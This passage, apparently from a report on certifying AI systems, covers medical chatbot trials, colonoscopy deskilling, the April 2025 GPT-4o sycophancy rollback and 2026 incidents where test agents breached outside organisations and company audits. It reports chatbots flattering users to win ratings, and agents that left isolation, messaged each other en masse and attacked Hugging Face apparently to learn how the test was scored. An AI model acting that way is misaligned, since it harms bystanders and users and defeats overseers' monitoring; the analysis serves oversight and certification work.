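Such a rerun needs enough questions to detect a fall in safety. Gringras calculated that if a model starts at 90 per cent safe, a comparison with 500 questions in each condition has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of about 5.8 points. With 50 questions in each, the fall would have to be about 22 points to have the same chance of being detected, so a quick check could easily miss a fall from 90 to 80 per cent. Comparing each question's old and new answers would make the check more sensitive, but the certificate should still state the smallest fall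 the retest could reliably have detected.

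## How patients and doctors change the results of medical AI

A certificate can specify the model, the scaffold and every permission but still leave out the person who reads the answer. In medicine, that person usually makes the decision. A patient describes symptoms to a chatbot, reads the reply and decides whether to call an ambulance. A doctor decides whether tissue that software has marked on a screen needs removing. Users can therefore change the results within a single conversation, and over months as their habits and skills adapt to the system.

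### A trial with 1,298 people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people judge medical problems. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a reader could reasonably suspect.

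The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, for most people a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant did at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group did significantly better than chatbot users at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high, although the paper's abstract says only that chatbot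 users did no better than the control group on either measure. (If chatbot users succeeded 34 per cent of the time, the control group would have succeeded about 48 per cent of the time.) The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a response, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

### Where the right answers were lost

The researchers also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation, which shows roughly where the right answers disappeared.

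| Share of cases with a relevant condition, in per cent | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| The participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

The first drop occurs because the model receives only what the participant types. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

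The models made mistakes too. In two conversations they began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In another, the model recommended Australia's emergency number to someone in Britain. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began.

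The second drop comes after the model has mentioned a right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 per cent of these suggestions were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

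Medical training doesn't necessarily solve this. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which physicians diagnosed only slightly better with a language model's help. In both studies the AI working alone did better than the doctors who used it.

### Benchmarks, simulated patients and satisfaction

A certifier would prefer a test that doesn't require a thousand people, and Bean and colleagues tried two. They first gave the models 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60 per cent. But a model's score on a condition poorly predicted how people did when they used that model for the same condition. In several cases, users scored below 20 per cent with a model that had scored above 80 per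 cent on the exam questions.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient without medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and choosing the right response 57.3 per cent of the time. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

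A certifier can't correct for simulated patients' greater success by subtracting a fixed number of points, because the gap between their results and real people's varies. Each 10-point increase in simulated patients' accuracy in choosing a response corresponded to an increase of only about 2 to 3 points in real people's, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. These results come from one simulator with one set of instructions. A better one might predict more, but someone would first have to check it against real people. Until then, simulated patients are useful for finding faults cheaply, but a good result with them isn't evidence that patients will do well.

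Users' opinions aren't a substitute either. Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group but were more likely to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated three chatbots' medical answers similarly favourably, while five physicians saw clear differences between them. The sample is tiny, but it also suggests that users' opinions are an unreliable measure of a chatbot's medical performance. This matters more if a developer also uses such ratings in training.

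The trial is stronger evidence about how to test medical chatbots than about any chatbot on sale in 2026. Its participants weren't ill, so they didn't feel the pain or fear that might change how a patient describes symptoms. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are much more capable. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. A chatbot that interviewed patients as a doctor does could plausibly avoid much of the first drop, but the second would remain if people still couldn't tell which suggestion to believe.

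### The same answer for different people

Even an answer that the user understands and follows may be safe for one person and not for another. Advice to skip meals for a day may be harmless for most adults but dangerous for someone who takes insulin.

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on general questions about health and money. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile. The average rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable people, but stayed the same or rose slightly for people with low vulnerability.

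Users may only partly fix this by describing their circumstances. When each question included up to five facts about the person, ratings for highly vulnerable people rose, but only to almost 4. The choice of facts doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. On health topics, an average of 4.5 of the five facts that users said they would be most likely to mention were also among the five that professionals considered most relevant. People may also disclose less than they say they would, given how much real participants left out in the trial by Bean and colleagues.

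The exact ratings may be unreliable because nobody validated o3's judgements against human experts' judgements. A model that has read a list of someone's hardships might mark down almost any advice. The pattern held for all three chatbots and both subjects, but o3 produced every rating. A certifier could use the same design but have clinicians rate the answers against a few profiles, then report a separate result for each group.

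### Colonoscopy before and after routine AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without AI once they were used to having it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after the change. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate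 without AI fell from 28.4 per cent (of 795 examinations) to 22.4 per cent (of 648), a fall of 6.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

A loss of skill or attention is a plausible cause. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support.

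The fall in the detection rate also has other plausible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The detection rate also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so any additional adenomas the doctors missed may have been mostly less dangerous ones.

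A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent after. The rates for inexperienced doctors were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. The confidence intervals allow a fall of up to about 5 percentage points in either group, so a large, lasting decline is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

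The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and may have recovered their old habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, but that would not help a hospital that keeps using the software and has to manage without it when it breaks down.

A test before release can't detect this kind of change, because any loss of skill appears after months of use. Accuracy tests of the software don't measure the doctors' skill, and a short trial mostly shows how doctors perform when the tool is new to them. The loss would also show up in examinations done with the software off, which software testers would have no reason to include.

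A later trial can also mislead if it has no baseline from before the doctors first used AI. In the Polish centres, the detection rate was 28.4 per cent before they introduced AI. Afterwards, it was 25.3 per cent with AI and 22.4 per cent without it. Comparing only the two later rates would suggest that AI gave a gain of 2.9 points, and would miss the higher rate before its introduction. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 could be due to chance, but Budzyń and colleagues suspect that a decline in unaided performance may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in some published trials.

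### What a certifier could require

| Requirement | Main cost | What it would detect or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with real users | Participants, and doctors to write and score cases | Users who omit symptoms or overlook the right answer | Rare harms and slow changes |
| Limits on who may use the system | Excluded people lose access | Use by groups for whom the answers proved unsafe | People who misstate their age or health |
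| Training with a test at the end | Staff time, again for each new employee | Users who misread the output | Bad habits that form later |
| Monitoring of unaided skill | Regular work with the AI switched off | A decline after months of use | Small declines, and the reason for a decline |

User trials can be cheaper than they sound. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, a total of about £2,900, and collected the data in under eight weeks. The time of seven doctors and the research team must have cost far more. But a certifier could reuse the scenarios for other products as long as developers didn't train on them. In this trial, the models named conditions correctly about 60 percentage points more often than their users did. A trial of this size would be much worse at finding rare harms, because a mistake that happens once in 1,000 conversations has only a 45 per cent chance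 of appearing at all in 600.

Limits on use are easy to write into a certificate, but they may exclude people who need the system. Kempermann and colleagues expect chatbots to become an important source of advice for vulnerable people who can't easily reach a professional. Excluding those people protects them only if they can get better help elsewhere. Restricting a hospital tool to qualified staff is much easier to justify. Hospitals can also train their staff. Nobody can realistically train the public, so a public chatbot's interface has to guide users instead, for example by asking where the pain is and when it started before offering any advice.

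A small clinic does too few examinations to monitor how well its doctors perform without AI. By the standard formula, a clinic needs about 1,250 examinations in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 30 to 25 per cent. The Polish centres each did about 200 in the three months before they introduced AI, so one centre would need about 19 months for each measurement. An individual doctor working at the average pace in that study would need more than seven years. Hospitals would have to either test doctors on recorded examinations or pool their figures, which is possible in countries with a national registry, such as Norway.

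Switching the AI off may also leave some patients worse off. Inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found polyps in 39.5 per cent of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9 per cent before they had it. AI made no significant difference for experienced doctors, so their patients would probably lose little.

In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. They don't consider every loss of unaided skill harmful, because a doctor who can rely on software to spot growths may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel. They think the danger arises when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need if the software is missing or wrong.

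### Responsibility for users

Developers can reasonably object that they can't answer for every user. They don't choose who opens a chatbot, can't make a patient mention a symptom and don't control how often a doctor practises. Testing a system with every kind of user is also impossible. Kempermann and colleagues, who want evaluations to use diverse profiles, concede that covering a vast number of users and situations may be intractable.

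This argument is convincing for individual users. One participant in the medical trial deliberately withheld information to see whether the chatbot's suggestions would fit it, and a developer should not lose a certificate because of that. But about half of the sampled conversations began with an incomplete description, and a developer can predict, measure and design for a problem that common.

A certificate could set a standard for a group of users without judging any single conversation. For example, it could require that adults in the UK choose the right level of care at least as often with the chatbot as with their usual sources. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, people using each of the three chatbots did about as well as the control group on that measure, but all three chatbots would have failed the same standard for naming conditions.

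Hospitals are better placed than developers to monitor doctors' skill, because they decide when the software is on and who practises without it. The EU's rules on human oversight also make the deployer responsible for competent staff. When patients use a public chatbot, no hospital is involved, and only the developer is likely to have the records that could show whether people describe their symptoms less carefully after a year of use. A certifier would need access to those records, or would have to state in the certificate that nobody has checked for this change.

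## How user ratings and product metrics shaped the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can also change an AI system through the ratings they give it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's two published accounts of what went wrong together describe a control loop that runs from users' ratings to the model and back to the users.

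### From a thumbs-up to a changed model

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI's second account of the update, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company used these ratings in training. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the answers, and the training process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

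OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't say how it weighted the signals. In an invented example where the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9, a small shift in weight toward the ratings could make training favor the flattering answer instead of the frank one.

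| Weight on users' ratings | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours frankness until the weight on users' ratings passes one third, and then it favours flattery, although users' opinions haven't changed at all.

The update also changed ChatGPT's memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler explanation in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which is that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Their New York Times investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it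 had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports a test that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

### The checks and the decision to launch

OpenAI ran several kinds of checks before the launch, including an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

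| Check | What it measured | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
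| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and usage | Users liked it |

OpenAI had no check specifically for sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it. Anthropic, a competitor, developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looked, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, and the company had just trained the model to earn the thumbs-up. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will probably do well in a test that counts approval.

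The doubts about the update came from people who had talked to the model. OpenAI says that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters to a certifier because a company that missed a problem needs better tests, whereas one that overruled a warning needs someone with the power to stop a launch.

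OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' doubts. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back daily. The rate at which users came back had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

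The update reached all users on Friday, 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users immediately began complaining about the model's flattery. One user jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the plan had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

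Public ridicule therefore led to a quick correction, but milder flattery might have gone unnoticed for longer. The late-March version that OpenAI restored may be an example. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve the gains in maths, science and coding.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was live for only a few days, so it probably explains few of these cases. A collection of news reports also can't establish how common such crises are or how often flattery caused them.

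### Experiments on flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, before the update. Overall, the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. This figure alone is weak evidence of flattery, because a model answering at random would side with the poster half the time. The comparison with human advice is more convincing.

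They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read an AI response that either supported them or agreed with Reddit. In the second, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after flattering answers than after critical ones.

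| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morality | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

People preferred flattery, and it changed their judgement. They also didn't seem to recognise it, since they called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Flattery affected their judgement less when they discussed their own conflicts, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

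The experiments' main weakness is that neither included a balanced answer. The critical model in the second experiment had instructions to treat the participant's behaviour as "morally unacceptable", so people may have been choosing between flattery and condemnation. They might have liked a fair answer just as much as the flattering one. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards and didn't check whether anyone apologised or came back. The Decoder reports that a later version of the study, published in *Science* in 2026, has three experiments, and that even the least sycophantic model in it validated users far more often than people did.

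### The commercial reason to flatter

If people prefer flattery, a developer can gain from supplying it. Users decide whether to return based on how the conversation felt, and the developer sees that decision within a day. The harm comes later and does not appear in the developer's usage figures. For example, a user may never repair a friendship, which also hurts the friend, who may not be a customer. Cheng and colleagues add that training on users' immediate reactions can strengthen the flattery even if nobody at the company wants it.

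OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks returning users because their return shows that ChatGPT is useful. People do go back to useful tools, but the return rate can't distinguish usefulness from flattery. Heavy use isn't necessarily a good sign either. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* reports that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes for users. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused those outcomes, because unhappy people may use it more.

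*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are repeating the history of social media, where firms earned money from engagement and competed for it at their users' expense. The evidence about the April launch supports a narrower claim, that good ratings and usage outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI doesn't mention competitors in its accounts of the launch.

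The best evidence of competitive pressure comes from October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year. This shows that competition had increased the pressure to raise usage, but it doesn't show why OpenAI launched the update six months earlier. A company without competitors would also want its subscribers to return. Flattery can also hurt a company in the market, as OpenAI discovered when users complained, and Anthropic had built its sycophancy test while selling in the same market.

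### After the update

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testers more influence and announce even subtle updates. The first figures for comparison came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new default model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

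These improvements are large, but OpenAI measured them itself, and it had trained the model to score well on the quality being measured. If the tests resembled the training signal, they would have the same weakness as the April A/B test. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that the short-term improvement is real but warns that training against obvious flattery could eventually make flattery subtler and more dangerous.

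Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Sycophancy remained common in the February 2026 models that Gringras tested.

OpenAI updated the default model again in October 2025. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluations for the update, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. But some users had complained that GPT-5 was cold, and the same month Altman said that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. User preferences thus influenced the product again, this time through a "friendly" personality that each customer can now choose.

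### Launch decisions as an object of certification

A certifier could have caught HH's sycophancy by testing the model alone, if the tests covered sycophancy. But a certificate for the March version would not have covered HH, and nobody could have predicted from the March weights that the next version would flatter people more. To judge whether later updates are likely to be safe, the certifier has to examine how the company makes them.

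The record of past launches is a useful source for a certifier. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and for each one a certifier could compare the test results, the testers' comments and the final decision. The cases where the measures disagreed are the most informative because they show which measure the company follows in practice. This may differ from its written policy, which can list safety first even if the company has put usage ahead of it every time.

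The certifier should also find out who can stop a launch, whether that person's pay depends on usage, and whether they have ever stopped one. In December 2025, 42 American attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other companies about sycophantic and delusional answers. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) lists their requests, which include named executives responsible for addressing the problem, safety tests, recall procedures, and independent audits. Naming an executive helps only if that person can overrule the people responsible for growth.

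To examine how ratings enter training, a certifier needs a list of the reward signals, the weight given to each, and any changes since the last version. Developers will want to keep these weights secret, so the certifier could read them in confidence and publish only whether users' reactions influence training and whether at least one important test was kept out of it. The system should be retested if the developer adds a signal based on users' behaviour or makes a large change to the weight of an existing signal.

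The retest could give the old and new versions the same questions and compare how often each endorses harmful or foolish plans. A sudden increase between versions is much easier to interpret than a single version's score, because it would be hard to agree on an acceptable level of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues note that their human baseline probably reflects American norms, and people elsewhere may expect different advice.

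### Certifying outcomes instead of procedures

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification to change what the market rewards. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to argue that buyers discount every company's claims because they can't tell a trustworthy AI system from an untrustworthy one with similar marketing. A company that spends heavily on safety then can't charge more for it, and has less reason to keep spending. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

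Their proposed remedy is an independent certificate based on outcomes, meaning a deployed system's effects on people over time. Test scores and company procedures would still count, but higher levels of the certificate would require increasingly strong evidence of benefit. They reviewed ten existing instruments, including the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and found that none requires such evidence. They answer the objection that buyers may not care by arguing that the certificate should be used in procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks. SOC 2 spread this way, because corporate customers began to demand it.

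This could work well for a school or hospital that buys a chatbot for other people to use, but it is less convincing for consumers who choose their own. Akerlof assumes that buyers would pick the better product if they could recognise it, but participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the answers that distorted their judgement. A label might change their minds. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may stop liking flattery once they can recognise it, but their experiments didn't test this.

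Another objection is that companies would optimise for the certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues don't answer it directly, although their reasoning implies it. They complain that companies treat minimum standards as the goal, and they expect outcome measures to work because organisations invest in whatever gets measured. Companies would presumably pursue a good outcome score just as hard, which would be welcome only if the score tracked real benefit. If the certifier asked users whether the chatbot had helped them, a flattering chatbot could earn the highest level. If it measured users' willingness to repair a relationship, the top score might go to a chatbot that tells everyone to apologise, even people who have been mistreated.

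Certifiers can make a measure harder to exploit by assigning users to the chatbot at random, following them for several months, and collecting the results themselves instead of relying on the developer. Using several measures would be safer than using one, since advice that dishonestly raises one score may lower another. Certifiers could also keep some measures secret and replace them regularly, but then companies wouldn't know exactly what standard they had to meet, and buyers would find it harder to compare certificates from different years.

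Time is a harder constraint, because at GPT-4o's pace of five major updates in about a year, a six-month study would usually end after the version it examined had been replaced. A certifier could still use the study to check whether its quick tests predict what happens to users, and then run those tests on every update. If the tests predicted this poorly, as the medical exam questions did for chatbot users, the certifier could honestly certify only the version in the study.

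## The 2026 test breaches and audits of whole AI companies

A certifier who examines how a company launches its products can still miss what it does with its models beforehand. In 2026, models from several AI companies broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Those organisations need not have been customers of the AI companies, so no product certificate protected them. The incidents strengthened the case for auditing whole AI companies. Illinois will require such an audit every year from 2028, and six companies have promised outside assessments in a voluntary accord with the White House.

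### Who noticed the breaches

In the largest incident, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

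Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, about three months or more before the public disclosure, though Anthropic may have told the affected organisations sooner. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases at Anthropic and also mentions Meta and OpenAI.

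These delays matter to an auditor as much as the breaches do. A company that spots a runaway test within minutes can stop it and warn the people affected. If the victim notices first, the company's monitoring has failed, whatever caused the breach.

### Developers, testing contractors and hosts

A test can go wrong at any of several organisations. The developer decides which model to test and who watches the test. It may hire a contractor to build the test environment, and a cloud host may supply the computers. The failures in this table are invented.

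| Organisation | A possible failure | Where an auditor would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It runs a test over a weekend with nobody assigned to watch | Staff rotas and alert records |
| Testing contractor | It leaves a connection open that the developer believes is closed | The contractor's configuration files |
| Outside host | It changes a network setting during maintenance and tells nobody | The host's record of changes |

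The word "misconfigured" leaves unclear which of these organisations made the mistake, and the remedy depends on which one did. A developer can fix its own rota. If a contractor left the connection open, the developer needs a way to check the contractor's work, and other developers who use the same contractor may have the same problem.

This control path consists of organisational dependencies, in which one organisation changes what a model can do because another relies on its work. LiteLLM's connection to the refund agent was also such a path, but it ended at a product that somebody had bought, whereas the path in the test breaches ended at a bystander.

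A certificate for a released product would have covered none of this. If the refund agent used the same model as one of the tests, its certificate could accurately describe the agent's tools, permissions and setting in the shop while another copy of the model was breaking into a third party's network. For Anthropic's internal model, there was no product to certify. A certifier who tested whether the refund agent tries to exceed its permissions might have found a worrying tendency in the model, but would not have learned whether the developer could notice and stop a test that had gone wrong.

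METR also concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. The test therefore created both the motive and the opportunity for the attack, and an auditor who checked only the barriers around the test would have missed the motive.

### What a company-wide audit examines

Six months before the attack, Brundage and colleagues had proposed audits that cover models under development and in internal use as well as products. Their auditors would look at four categories of risk:

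- intentional misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack
- unintended behaviour, including errors and the pursuit of wrong goals
- information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- emergent social phenomena, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that encourage self-harm

The test breaches belong mainly to the second category, and the harm from GPT-4o's flattery belongs to the fourth. In each category, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare what the company does with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

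Brundage and colleagues deliberately left "structural" risks off the list, such as the gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI. The audit would therefore not cover the possible decline in how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI. They compared their categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the categories covered every case of serious harm from the most advanced systems. This is reassuring about sudden harms, but the database can miss gradual ones, because people record only the incidents they notice, and a doctor who slowly gets worse at finding growths may never cause a noticeable incident.

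For every category, the auditor would examine three parts of the company. The first is its models and systems, including safeguards and private versions for particular customers. The second is computing hardware, because a company that can't account for what its computers are running may have training runs or agents that its own managers don't know about. The third is governance, which includes who approves a test, who responds to an incident, and whether staff cut corners in practice. Examining governance also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the other evidence, since a test log is more reliable if the person who wrote it had no reason to make the test look successful.

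### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits of the same company can justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. The cost figures are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system through its interface, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
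| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, past incidents, full safety cases and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
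| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | Very little, apart from the absence of wholly new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought early investment might make both possible in 2027.

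An AAL-1 audit would probably have missed the faulty tests, because it concentrates on one system and covers little of the rest of the company. An AAL-2 auditor could read incident reports and inspect a sample of tests, but the sample could miss the faulty ones. If a company had 200 test set-ups, four of them misconfigured, an auditor who inspected 20 at random would have only about a 35 per cent chance of finding any of the four. Inspecting 100 would raise the chance to about 94 per cent. An auditor can do better by inspecting the riskiest tests first, provided the company has labelled them correctly.

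AAL-3 comes closest to the kind of audit needed for these breaches, since the auditor would follow the company's activities as they happen. More than 70,000 messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated should be hard to overlook. But an AAL-3 auditor also assumes that the monitoring works. If the company's logs don't record what the agents send each other, the auditor won't see it either.

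Even at the higher levels, an audit covers only one developer. The auditor can read the developer's contract with a testing contractor, but has no automatic right to enter the contractor's offices or inspect its files. Developers could solve much of this by writing a right of inspection into their contracts. Hosts with thousands of customers would probably refuse, and the auditor would then have to list them as unexamined.

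### The Illinois audit

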